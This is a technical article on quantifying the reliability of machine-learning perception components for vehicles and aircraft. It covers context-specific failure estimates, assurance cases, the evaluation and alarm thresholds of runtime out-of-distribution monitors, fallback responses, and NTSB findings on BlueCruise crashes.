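The researchers tested this with an object detector on 10,000 street images from the United States, labelled by weather and time of day. Each person in an image was one trial:

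| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

For the foggy images, the calculation is (5 + 1) / (22 + 2) = 0.25. The pooled rate of 0.653 does not reflect this weakness, because the 22 people in fog make up less than 0.1 per cent of the total.

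Herd and colleagues present the foggy case mainly as a shortage of data, which requires more testing or a restriction on use. The detector also appears to perform worse in fog. If the 22 trials were independent, plausible success rates would range from about 0.10 to 0.44, all well below 0.65. But several of the people may have been in the same few images, which would make the evidence weaker.

Averaging the estimates for individual situations, weighted by how often each situation occurs, gives an overall rate. With the frequencies in the dataset, this is again 0.653. An operator in a foggy valley can use different weights. If a tenth of the people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, the expected rate would fall to about 0.61.

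An expected rate is less cautious than a wrapper's upper bound. For the foggy images, the estimated miss rate is 0.75, while the upper bound at 99.9 per cent confidence is about 0.96. The difference is greatest when there is hardly any data. The dataset contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The formula gives a success rate of (0 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 0.33, with an uncertainty of 0.67. One miss doesn't prove that the detector always fails in these conditions, but a success rate of a third would be hard to defend in a safety argument when the detector has never detected a truck in them.

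### When the situation is uncertain

When it is uncertain which situation the system is in during operation, CUBICS divides each result between the possible situations. If the probability of rain is 0.8 and of dry weather 0.2, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 of a failure to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry-weather count.

Misclassified context makes rare situations look safer than they are. Herd and colleagues tested this by reassigning some clear-day results to snowy nights, for which they had plenty of data, and to foggy dawns, for which they had very little. The estimate for snowy nights rose moderately, but even a small amount of misplaced data visibly changed the estimate for foggy dawns.

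The size of this effect follows from the counts in the table. If the system wrongly assigns just 1 per cent of the clear-day results to foggy dawn, it adds about 27.6 detections and 14.8 misses. The estimate becomes

(5 + 27.6 + 1) / (22 + 42.4 + 2) ≈ 0.51

which is twice the original value. With 10 per cent, it rises to 0.63, close to the pooled rate.

The reported uncertainty falls as more results are misplaced, which makes an estimate that is too high look more reliable. Herd and colleagues write that the uncertainty increases, but their formula for it depends only on the number of trials, and misplaced results add to that number. Adding 1 per cent of the clear-day results lowers the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030.

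Dividing the evidence between contexts doesn't solve this. If a weather classifier gives every clear-day image a 1 per cent probability of foggy dawn, CUBICS still adds the same 27.6 detections and 14.8 misses to the foggy-dawn counts, in small fractions. Rare situations therefore need more accurate context information than common ones. For rare situations, engineers could accept only results whose context has been confirmed, for instance by a weather station or by a person who checks the images.

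### Conditions that are not on the list

Calculating the overall rate also means assuming that the list of situations is complete. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their method cannot account for conditions nobody has met or imagined. Their weather labels were clear, overcast, rainy, snowy and foggy. A system limited to these labels would have to put an image with forest fire smoke under one of them, perhaps foggy, and count the result there.

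The weights cause the difficulty. If w_i is the share of situation i among the listed situations and f_i is its failure rate, the average is Σ w_i f_i. The weights add up to 1, which leaves no room for anything else. The complete bound is

P(failure) ≤ (1 − p_OOS) × Σ w_i f_i + p_OOS

where p_OOS now also covers conditions missing from the list. Suppose engineers divide the stop sign recogniser's valid context into three situations, with these invented upper bounds:

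| Situation | Share of encounters | Failure bound | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.00090 |
| Rain | 0.09 | 0.004 | 0.00036 |
| Snow | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.00020 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.00146 |

The total is well below the target of 0.002. With a p_OOS of 0.0005, it rises to 0.00196, which is only just acceptable. With a p_OOS of 0.001, it is 0.00246, so the recogniser misses the target even though the estimates for all three situations are unchanged.

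Adding a fourth situation called "other" would not remove the need for p_OOS. The failure rate for "other" would come from the unusual conditions recorded so far, such as smoke and hail, which are of little help in predicting failures under the next unusual condition. A longer list of specific conditions reduces p_OOS but leaves more combinations with hardly any data.

### The context claim in an assurance case

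An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. It breaks a general claim into smaller ones that engineers can support separately. According to Herd and colleagues, industry rarely has complete statistics for a whole system, so its safety cases combine calculations for some components with qualitative arguments for the rest.

Kläs and colleagues divide the argument for a data-driven component into two branches. The first shows that the failure probability is below a numerical target. The second shows that the developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, even if that means going beyond the target. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs fit well in the second branch, because they may prevent accidents but nobody can say how many.

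The numerical branch has six supporting claims. The table shows their figures in the stop sign example, with the evidence for each and the part that remains a judgement:

| Claim | Figure | Evidence | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component's target follows from the system's target | 0.002 | Safety analysis of the whole car | How much risk is acceptable |
| The recogniser rarely fails inside the valid context | p_test | Test on 100,000 images | Whether the images represent real driving |
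| The car is rarely outside the valid context | p_OOS = 0.0005 | Fleet records, history of sign changes | Future use, future changes and unknown conditions |
| The output check catches some failures | d_fail = 0.30 | 85 of about 200 failures caught | Whether failures on the road resemble those in the test |
| The context monitor catches some out-of-scope use | d_OOS = 0.495 | Accuracy of GPS and the map | What share of out-of-scope use happens abroad |
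| The test data are good enough | 1 in 1,000 labels wrong | Repeated labelling | Whether the annotators share the same mistakes |

The third claim, about context, has to name the valid context, the period and the kind of use, for example: "Until the end of 2027, at most 5 in 10,000 stop sign encounters of privately owned cars will be outside public streets in Germany or involve a sign that is not in the 2026 catalogue." A reviewer can check the locations against fleet records and the signs against the authorities' plans. The reviewer can also see what the claim leaves out, such as snow on signs. The engineers must either cover snow in their tests or add it to the claim and raise the estimate.

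International guidance on the calculations is still in development. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* is a 30-month project with partners from industry, research and standardisation, and its results contribute to ISO/IEC TS 25223, a technical specification on uncertainty in AI systems.

The context claim deserves at least as much effort as the tests. With 100,000 test images and a p_OOS of 0.0005, the recogniser is allowed to miss about 0.106 per cent of the signs. Doubling the number of test images would raise this to about 0.119 per cent. Halving p_OOS would raise it to about 0.127 per cent with no new images, as long as the lower figure comes from better records or tighter limits on use and not from a more optimistic expert estimate.

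## Testing the monitor and setting its alarm level

A monitor that rejects every input stops every error but makes the system useless. Engineers therefore have to measure how many errors a monitor stops and how many correct answers it discards, then choose an alarm level that balances the two.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures for this. In their simplest form, for n labelled test inputs, they are

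- safety gain: SG = (inputs where the model is wrong and the monitor rejects) / n
- residual hazard: RH = (inputs where the model is wrong and the monitor accepts) / n
- availability cost: AC = (inputs where the model is right and the monitor rejects) / n

The following table applies them to ten invented images:

| Image | Model | Monitor | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Accepts | – |
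| 2 | Right | Accepts | – |
| 3 | Right | Rejects | Availability cost |
| 4 | Wrong | Rejects | Safety gain |
| 5 | Right | Accepts | – |
| 6 | Wrong | Accepts | Residual hazard |
| 7 | Right | Accepts | – |
| 8 | Right | Rejects | Availability cost |
| 9 | Wrong | Rejects | Safety gain |
| 10 | Right | Accepts | – |

The results are SG = 0.2, RH = 0.1 and AC = 0.2. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's own error rate, here 0.3, because the monitor doesn't change the model's answers.

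A monitor can have a low residual hazard just because it rejects many images, so it helps to compare it with random rejection. This monitor rejected four of the ten images and caught 2 errors, while rejecting four at random would catch 1.2 on average. The error rate among the accepted images fell from 3 in 10 without the monitor to 1 in 6 with it.

### The runway experiments

In their runway experiments of April 2026, Dario and colleagues used these measures to compare three monitors. The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small network that can process images in real time. They trained it on runway images for 20 passes through the data. They counted its output for an image as wrong if it missed the runway or drew any box that didn't match the runway closely enough.

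The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of them used in training. Before the detector ran, one monitor checked whether the aircraft was inside the landing cone, and another checked the four image statistics, such as brightness. After the detector ran, a third monitor compared values from one of the network's last layers with boxes drawn around the values from correct training detections.

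All figures in the table are percentages. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Landing cone | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Cone and statistics | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
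| Cone and internal values | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| Statistics and internal values | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together, the three monitors reduced the share of images with an undetected error from 20.2 to 10.5 per cent. They caught about 215 errors but also rejected correct results on about 690 images, or 31.1 per cent of the total.

The monitors catch mostly different errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that they complement each other, because each combination gained nearly as much as the sum of its members' separate gains. But rejecting the same number of images at random would have left a residual hazard of about 12 per cent, not much worse than the 10.5 per cent left with the monitors. The detector was still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the images that all three monitors accepted.

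On these ordinary images, adding the check of image statistics to the other two monitors worked no better than rejecting more images at random. It raised the safety gain from 7.4 to 9.7 per cent and the loss of availability from 20.3 to 31.1 per cent, while the error rate among accepted images stayed the same.

### Fog and noise

The corrupted images give a very different picture of the same monitors. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of corruption at three strengths to every test image, which made 15 further test sets for the two monitors that depend on the image. Fog and noise had opposite effects on the balance between safety and availability (again in percentages of all images):

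| Corruption | Wrong without monitor | Statistics: residual hazard | Statistics: availability cost | Internal values: residual hazard | Internal values: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2 | 15.3 | 31.1 | 19.2 | 7.6 |
| Medium fog | 26.1 | 6.2 | 58.7 | 20.4 | 8.6 |
| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 1.2 | 66.6 | 21.3 | 9.0 |
| Light noise | 31.9 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 28.0 | 11.4 |
| Medium noise | 60.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 56.3 | 14.6 |
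| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 76.9 | 8.5 |

Of the images that the statistics check rejected, the detector had got about 70 per cent right in heavy fog but only about 18 per cent in heavy noise.

The availability cost of the statistics check fell from 67.9 to 18.4 per cent as the noise grew, because there were fewer correct answers to reject. The monitor still rejected practically every image at all three noise levels. Engineers who compare availability costs across test sets should therefore also look at the share of correct answers rejected, which was close to 100 per cent each time.

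Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use, and that all three types of monitor have this problem.

### From single images to the whole system

A count of rejected images doesn't show what the rejections do to a landing or a journey. The aircraft might ignore one rejected image if the next is good, or abandon the landing at the first alarm. The full definitions of Guerin and colleagues allow for this by scoring what happens to the system afterwards:

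- SG = average of (safety with the monitor − safety without it)
- RH = average of (safety with a perfect model − safety with the monitor)
- AC = average of (mission progress without the monitor − mission progress with it)

They tested the difference in a driving simulator. A pedestrian steps out between parked cars, and an emergency brake stops the car if a detector finds someone in its path. The monitor stops the car when the image contrast is too low or when the detected boxes change implausibly from one frame to the next. Over 53 runs with various image faults, the results were:

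| What they scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard with little downside when scored by image. When scored by outcome, it prevented about four of eight accidents and reduced driving time by 80 per cent. A single false alarm ended a run because the simulated car never started again. A car that could resume driving would lose less time, but the image scores would not measure that loss either.

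Rejecting a good answer can also be dangerous. In another test, a monitor checked possible emergency landing sites for a drone. If it wrongly rejected the only safe site, the drone had to open its parachute wherever it was. The monitor removed about 80 per cent of the hazard when Guerin and colleagues scored each site separately, but only about a third when they scored the site the drone finally used.

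The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes the usual way to measure how a monitor affects safety and availability, which is to run the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor. Accidents that the monitor prevents count as added safety, and unnecessary interventions count as lost availability.

### Why most alarms may be false

If departures from the valid context are rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. The calculations below are illustrations based on the stop sign example of Kläs and colleagues, not measured results.

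Take a million stop sign encounters with an out-of-scope probability, p_OOS, of 0.0005. Let the monitor detect 80 per cent of the encounters outside the valid context and raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of those inside it. Of the 500 encounters outside, it detects 400. Of the 999,500 inside, it flags 9,995. The share of alarms that are true is

400 / (400 + 9,995) = 3.8 per cent

or about 4 per cent. In general, with detection rate d and false-alarm rate f,

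P(outside | alarm) = p_OOS × d / (p_OOS × d + (1 − p_OOS) × f)

On a test set with equal numbers of encounters inside and outside the intended context, 99 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be true. For half of its alarms on the road to be true, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.04 per cent.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces this problem in computer security to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting network intruders, and finds that false-alarm rates have hardly improved since. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives a recent example from the detection of AI-generated images. If 1 per cent of images were AI-generated, 57 per cent of one detector's alarms would be true. A combination of detectors had a false-alarm rate 9.4 times as high, and only 13 per cent of its alarms would be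 true.

### Combining observations

The monitor can wait for several observations before it raises an alarm. With the same figures, and assuming that the observations are independent, the effect is large:

| Rule for an alarm | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One observation | 80% | 1% | 4% |
| Two out of two | 64% | 0.01% | 76% |
| At least three out of five | 94% | 0.001% | 98% |

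Real observations are rarely independent. Suppose one in ten false alarms has a cause, such as a low sun, that lasts through all five observations. The false-alarm rate for the last rule then can't fall below 0.1 per cent, and only about 32 per cent of alarms are true. Similarly, a monitor that can't recognise a redesigned sign will miss it in all five observations.

Spacing the observations 10 seconds apart makes them more independent, but five of them then span 40 seconds, and a car at 70 km/h travels almost 800 metres in that time.

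A fixed number of observations also wastes time when the evidence is already strong. The *cumulative sum* method, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence as it arrives. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, write it as

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln(g(x_t) / f(x_t))), starting from S_0 = 0

where f(x_t) is the probability of the new observation inside the valid context and g(x_t) its probability outside. The monitor raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold b. The sum never falls below 0, so a long quiet period doesn't delay the detection of a later change.

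In the example, a flagged observation adds ln(0.8 / 0.01) = 4.4, and an unflagged one subtracts 1.6. With b = 8, two flagged observations in a row give 8.8 and trigger the alarm. If an unflagged one comes between them, the sum is 7.2 and the monitor continues without raising an alarm.

Guo and Su judge such methods by two averages, the *mean time to false alarm* when nothing has changed, and the *detection delay* from a change to the alarm, for the least favourable timing of the change. For the example, with one observation every 10 seconds, these are:

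| Rule | Detection delay | Mean time to false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any flagged observation | 1.25 observations, 13 seconds | 100 observations, 17 minutes |
| CUSUM with b = 8 | 2.8 observations, 28 seconds | Nearly 10,000 observations, 27 hours |

The comparison again assumes that observations are independent and that the engineers know g, which means knowing what data outside the valid context look like. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) measured how such knowledge affects detection delay for a model that predicts the paths of other road users. The CUSUM version with the most information about the errors before and after the change had a delay of 3 samples, while two versions with less information had delays of 5 and 8 samples.

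Ordinary driving can also look like a change. Guo and Su found that prediction errors switch between a low and a high level even in familiar traffic. The high level accounted for 6 to 42 per cent of the errors, depending on the model and dataset. They therefore estimate the current level and adjust the threshold to it.

Waiting longer doesn't always help. In the simulated control tasks in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021), comparing observations with predictions further ahead lengthened the detection delay without reducing false alarms.

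### Choosing the alarm level

The right false-alarm rate depends on what a false alarm costs and what a true one saves. Raising alarms is worthwhile as long as the false-alarm rate stays below

f* = p / (1 − p) × d × (saving from a true alarm) / (cost of a false alarm)

where p is the share of cases that need an alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, derive a detailed version of this for robots that stop and start a task again after an alarm. They tested it on two learned controllers for a simulated robot arm. Even a perfect detector, which recognised every failure immediately, could afford a false-alarm rate of only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent. A real monitor with a nominal rate of 5 per cent made the robot slower than no monitor at all.

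Those limits are low partly because a failure in the simulation only wasted time. In the stop sign example, there are 25 false alarms for every true one, so the monitor is worthwhile if a true alarm prevents at least 25 times as much harm as a false one causes. That is plausible if a true alarm prevents an accident and a false one only slows the car, but less plausible if every alarm stops the car on a motorway.

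*BATON* (2026), a benchmark on predicting when control passes between a driver and an assistance system, sets thresholds by false alarms per hour of driving, because this reflects what drivers experience better than a percentage of images does. At one false alarm per hour, the better of two models on one task correctly predicted 7 per cent of the events. On another task the figure was 28 per cent, but only 12 per cent with three seconds' warning.

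An alarm level chosen on one set of drives may give a different alert rate on another. *TriDrive* (2026), a study of driver monitoring, set the thresholds of three systems to give 20 alerts an hour on validation data. On test data, the systems gave between 9 and 18 alerts an hour in manual driving and between 13 and 25 with driver assistance engaged.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a robot monitor that updates its threshold during operation, with a target of false alarms in 10 per cent of successful runs. The false-alarm rate stayed at 8 to 9 per cent in most simulated tests, but reached 19 to 37 per cent when several changes occurred together. The update has to use only successful runs, because when it used every run, the monitor came to treat failures as normal and flagged 29 per cent of them instead of 94 per cent.

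### Building a fair test set

All these figures depend on the test data. Engineers can easily produce synthetic corruptions and control their strength, but these change only the image. Real fog also makes drivers slow down and switch on their lights. A test set for the stop sign recogniser should therefore include real drives in fog, in snow and across the French border, as well as synthetically corrupted images. Where real departures are too rare or dangerous, engineers can simulate the hazard itself instead of only adding noise. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) does this for traffic prediction by changing road users' movements in ways that a sensor failure, a snow-covered road or an emergency vehicle cutting in might.

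The engineers should count departures rather than images, because a thousand frames from one foggy drive show only one departure. If a monitor detects all 14 independent departures in a test, its detection rate for that kind of departure is above 80 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. To show a false-alarm rate below 0.04 per cent with the same confidence, the engineers need about 7,500 independent ordinary observations with no false alarms.

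Some of the tested departures from the ODD should lie close to its boundary. For the landing cone, the tests should include approaches at 2.9 and 3.1 nautical miles as well as at 10. Most of DLR's flights outside the ODD were too far outside it to test its limits. Results for each distance from the boundary are more useful than one average.

Engineers also need to test the monitor in places they did not use to train the model or set the alarm level. Otherwise, the monitor can appear to have few false alarms just because they developed it with data from the same road. If they use data to set the alarm level, that data needs to come from a third group of places.

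Finally, some recordings should contain gradual transitions in their original order. The runway experiments scored each image separately, so they could not measure how long an alarm takes. Slowly increasing rain has no single moment of change, but the engineers can start timing when it passes the written limit of 2.5 mm per hour. They then record how long the monitor takes to raise the alarm and how hard it is raining by then. They should decide beforehand whether an alarm just before the limit counts as false.

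### Departures that nobody thought of

Even a carefully built test set contains only departures that someone thought of. Engineers can get some idea of how a monitor performs on departures nobody anticipated by holding out whole types. They might set the alarm level using fog, noise and changed brightness, test the monitor on blur, and then repeat with another type held out.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed testing outlier detectors with three datasets. One contains normal images, another has outliers for tuning the detector, and the third has a different kind of outlier for testing it. Earlier tests had used the same kind of outlier for both tuning and testing. With three datasets, existing methods were clearly less accurate, and on realistic, high-resolution images their accuracy was close to chance.

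*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* examined how to set the threshold when the threat is unknown. The researchers tested 24 monitors against nine threats, including unfamiliar objects, blur and deliberate attacks. The best thresholds came from ordinary images combined with examples of the threat that the monitor would later face. Adding the eight other threats instead did not make up for the missing one. Without knowledge of the threat, it was better to use ordinary images alone and choose the threshold with the highest value of

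√(share of errors rejected × share of correct answers accepted)

A more common measure, the F1 score, led to a threshold that rejected everything in 116 of 864 experiments.

In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of tuning data can even change which detector looks best. Their tuning method needs only the training data. They remove a few randomly chosen classes, train the network on the rest, and treat the removed classes as outliers when tuning the detector. They repeat this with other classes and choose the settings that work best on average. For a traffic sign recogniser, engineers could leave out yield signs in one round and speed limits in the next. This imitates the arrival of a new kind of sign well, but it does not imitate the effect of a dirty lens.

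An average over the held-out types can hide poor performance on one of them. Dario and colleagues set the limits of their image statistics from training images alone, so all five corruptions were new to the monitor. At medium strength, it caught every error caused by defocus blur but only 16 per cent of the errors on images with frosted blur. The worst result is therefore a better guide than the average to how well the monitor might handle an unknown departure.

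Engineers can also search for weaknesses automatically. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses a generative model to produce plausible outliers and looks for those that the detector most confidently accepts as normal. This search revealed weaknesses that earlier tests of leading detectors had missed. It covers only images the generative model can produce, so a model trained on today's road signs might never produce the redesigned stop sign.

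## Responding to an alarm and keeping the definition current

An alarm improves safety only if the response is safe in the conditions that triggered it. The system can ignore one output, switch to another source, limit its speed or operating area, hand over to a person, or stop. These responses take different amounts of time, and each depends on something that may fail for the same reason as the component.

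### Ignoring an output or switching to another source

Ignoring one output is the fastest response. If a camera delivers 10 images a second, dropping one delays the answer by a tenth of a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels about 2 metres. Dropping an image is enough for a brief disturbance, such as a wiper crossing the lens. The rest of the system must treat the missing answer as "unknown", because treating it as "no stop sign" would turn a doubtful answer into a dangerous one. Engineers also have to limit how many images in a row the system may ignore, because waiting for the next image doesn't help when every image has the same problem, as in France.

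Switching to another source takes longer if the system first waits to see whether the problem persists. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes an unmanned aircraft that uses a wing-mounted camera and two alternative neural networks to follow the centre line of a runway while taxiing. In simulation, the first network performed better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the lens. The second was less sensitive to dirt, so a monitor can switch to it when it detects dirt in one of those places.

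He and Schumann's example switching rule for blurred images has four conditions. Centre line tracking must be active, the local time must be after 11:00, the image must have been blurred for at least 10 seconds, and the second network must not have been active in the last 20 seconds. If neither network is suitable, the monitor switches to a conventional fallback component that engineers have verified separately. They give no measurements of how well the switching works, and they leave sudden jumps in the control signal during a switch to future work.

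A 10-second wait may be acceptable for an aircraft rolling slowly along a runway, but a car at 70 km/h travels 194 metres in that time. The second source must also be independent of the cause of the alarm. If a recogniser trained on German signs raises an alarm in France, a map of French stop signs could replace it, but another network trained on German signs would be of little use.

### Restricting speed or area

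Sometimes a system can continue safely under narrower conditions. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the *restricted operational domain*, the part of the operational design domain (ODD) in which a vehicle can still function with its present faults. For example, if a sensor fault shortens the distance at which the vehicle detects obstacles, it may still be able to drive in part of its ODD.

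Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020) summarise the design in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*. Health monitors report on the vehicle's equipment to a manager, which determines the current restrictions. A second program checks whether the vehicle is inside the restricted domain. A supervisor then selects a mode of operation, such as an emergency manoeuvre. Colwell built a proof of concept in a University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*.

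A simple calculation shows how a fault can become a speed limit. A car must be able to stop within the distance r at which it detects an obstacle, so its speed v has to satisfy

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ r

where t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. With a reaction time of 1 second, the highest speeds are:

| Detection range | Deceleration | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 4 m/s² | 88 km/h |
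| 50 m | 4 m/s² | 59 km/h |
| 100 m | 2 m/s² | 65 km/h |
| 50 m | 2 m/s² | 44 km/h |

Suppose the ODD allows 70 km/h and a fault cuts the detection range from 100 to 50 metres. A car travelling at 70 km/h is then outside its restricted domain until it slows to 59 km/h, which takes about 1.5 seconds at 2 m/s². During that time, it could not stop in time for an obstacle that appears at 50 metres. Engineers have to include this transition in the risk estimate.

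*Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, by Mut, Sauter and colleagues, makes a similar proposal for a car with weakened brakes, which could drive more slowly or keep a larger distance from other traffic. If the system can't find a suitable restricted domain, it may still have to stop. The two-page proposal contains no tests.

Restrictions work best when engineers know how the problem affects performance. Slowing down in rain gives the stop sign recogniser more images of each sign, but this doesn't help if the recogniser has never learned the sign's design. The engineers also need evidence that the component works in the restricted domain, which they can get by testing it with the fault present.

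According to Nolte and colleagues, choosing a new speed or route can take seconds, but critical errors need a much faster reaction. They therefore argue that a vehicle should be able to adapt its driving decisions to its remaining capabilities and may also need a separate fallback layer for emergencies.

### Handing over to a person

A driver who is not watching the road needs time to understand the situation. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request before the system begins to stop the car. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds. The system has to drive safely throughout this time, so the request must come before the car leaves the valid context.

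An automated car can hand over control in time at a national border, because the system knows its position and speed. For weather and road works, the car needs information from further along the road. CEDR, the association of European road authorities, describes scenarios in which a vehicle receives this information early enough to hand over. If nobody has reported a sudden fog bank, the car does not have enough time to do so.

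A remote operator can take over a driverless vehicle, but this depends on a radio link that may fail. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, give the example of an automated car that reaches a construction site it cannot handle. The car signals for a remote operator, who begins to drive it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car and the automated system is outside its ODD, so neither can be relied on to bring the car to a safe stop.

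They propose allowing remote driving only where the car can carry out a *minimal risk manoeuvre* without the operator, which aims to bring the vehicle to a stable stop with as little risk as possible. A dedicated on-board system would perform the manoeuvre, and the conditions in which that system works would limit both automated and remote driving. The operator would not be allowed to drive through some construction sites even with a perfect connection, but there would be no need to prove that the connection will never fail.

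### Stopping

Braking at 4 m/s² takes about 5 seconds and 47 metres from 70 km/h, and about 9 seconds and 163 metres from 130 km/h. But a stationary car can also be a hazard. In earlier work, several members of Brettin's group simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They judged this response unsafe under their assumptions about braking and reaction times. According to the British guidance document BSI Flex 1886, a straight-line stop is also unlikely to be low-risk in many driving scenarios.

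A car that pulls over needs working perception to find a free space. Brettin and colleagues therefore distinguish a minimal risk condition, in which the risk is the lowest the car can achieve but may still be unacceptable, from a safe state.

An aircraft can't stop in the air. If the runway detector raises an alarm during the approach, the crew can break off the landing and climb, but they then need another way to land, such as radio guidance or a clear view of the runway.

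The following table applies these points to the stop sign recogniser. Its entries are judgements, not test results.

| Cause of the alarm | Switch to a map of stop signs | Slow down | Hand over to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car enters France | Works if the map covers France | Does not make an unfamiliar sign recognisable | Works if the driver is attentive |
| Dense fog | Works if the position is accurate | Helps | The driver also sees less |
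| Dirt on the lens | Works if the position is accurate | Helps only if part of the picture is clear | Works if the driver is attentive |
| Loss of satellite position | May give the signs for the wrong junction | Does not restore the position | Works if the driver is attentive |

No single fallback works in every case. Engineers can test each combination of alarm and fallback by triggering the alarm under the conditions that cause it. Testing the handover only on a clear day would not show whether a driver can take over in fog.

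### Separate limits for leaving and resuming

A system that uses the same limit for leaving and resuming operation may switch back and forth. Suppose a car's ODD allows rainfall below 2.5 mm per hour, and the rain sensor gives these readings, one per minute:

2.3, 2.6, 2.4, 2.7, 2.4, 2.6, 2.2, 1.9, 1.4, 1.3, 1.2

With a single limit of 2.5, the component stops and restarts three times in six minutes. If it stops at 2.5 but resumes only after three consecutive readings below 1.5, it stops once, at the second reading, and resumes at the last. Engineers call this use of two limits *hysteresis*.

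The limit for resuming should be inside the ODD by more than the usual variation in the readings. With a larger gap, the component is switched off and on less often but stays off for longer. Without a rule for resuming, a single false alarm ends the journey, as it did in the braking simulation by Guerin and colleagues.

Waiting times can also prevent rapid switching. He and Schumann's rule uses them instead of separate limits, requiring 10 seconds before a switch and 20 seconds before a return to the same network. But waiting before switching away prolongs the use of a component that may already be outside its valid context. When the danger is immediate, it is safer to switch away at once and wait only before resuming use.

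An alarm may stop before its cause is gone. If a camera fault triggered the alarm, the image statistics may briefly return to normal while the fault remains. For equipment faults and permanent changes to the road, it makes sense to require a repair or an engineer's decision before the component resumes.

### Two road investigations from 2026

Both investigations concern systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road, so the driver must always be ready to take over.

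The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't impose them. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. One happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, in a work zone on a motorway in Philadelphia where the speed limit had been reduced from 55 mph to 45 mph (72 km/h). A Ford travelling at 72 mph (117 km/h) in hands-free mode hit a stationary car and pushed it into another, killing both drivers. According to the records, neither the Ford's driver nor the system braked or steered before the impact.

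Ford's conditions for hands-free driving included a mapped motorway, visible lane markings, a driver looking ahead and a speed of at most 80 mph. A work zone alone did not restrict the system, although closed or narrowed lanes usually did. Even with the speed-limit function on, drivers could choose a cruising speed up to 20 mph above the limit. At speeds above 65 mph, the car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from traffic ahead, was designed not to slow for stationary vehicles. Ford chose this threshold to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges that the sensors mistook for vehicles.

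The system's checks therefore allowed hands-free driving in a situation that its sensors could not handle well. The NTSB concluded that both crashes were probably outside the capabilities of the cars' collision avoidance systems, because the vehicles ahead were stationary, it was night and the Fords were travelling at motorway speed.

A context monitor with a stricter definition could have helped in Philadelphia by refusing hands-free mode in the work zone or requiring the car to keep to the speed limit. According to the investigators, at 45 mph the collision avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. At the same deceleration, the braking distance from 72 mph is about 2.6 times as long as from 45 mph.

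A rule about work zones would not have affected the other crash, in San Antonio, where a Ford travelling at 75 mph hit a stationary car on a motorway with a 70 mph limit. A ban on hands-free driving above 65 mph could have applied in both cases, but it would also have made the system unavailable in much ordinary motorway traffic.
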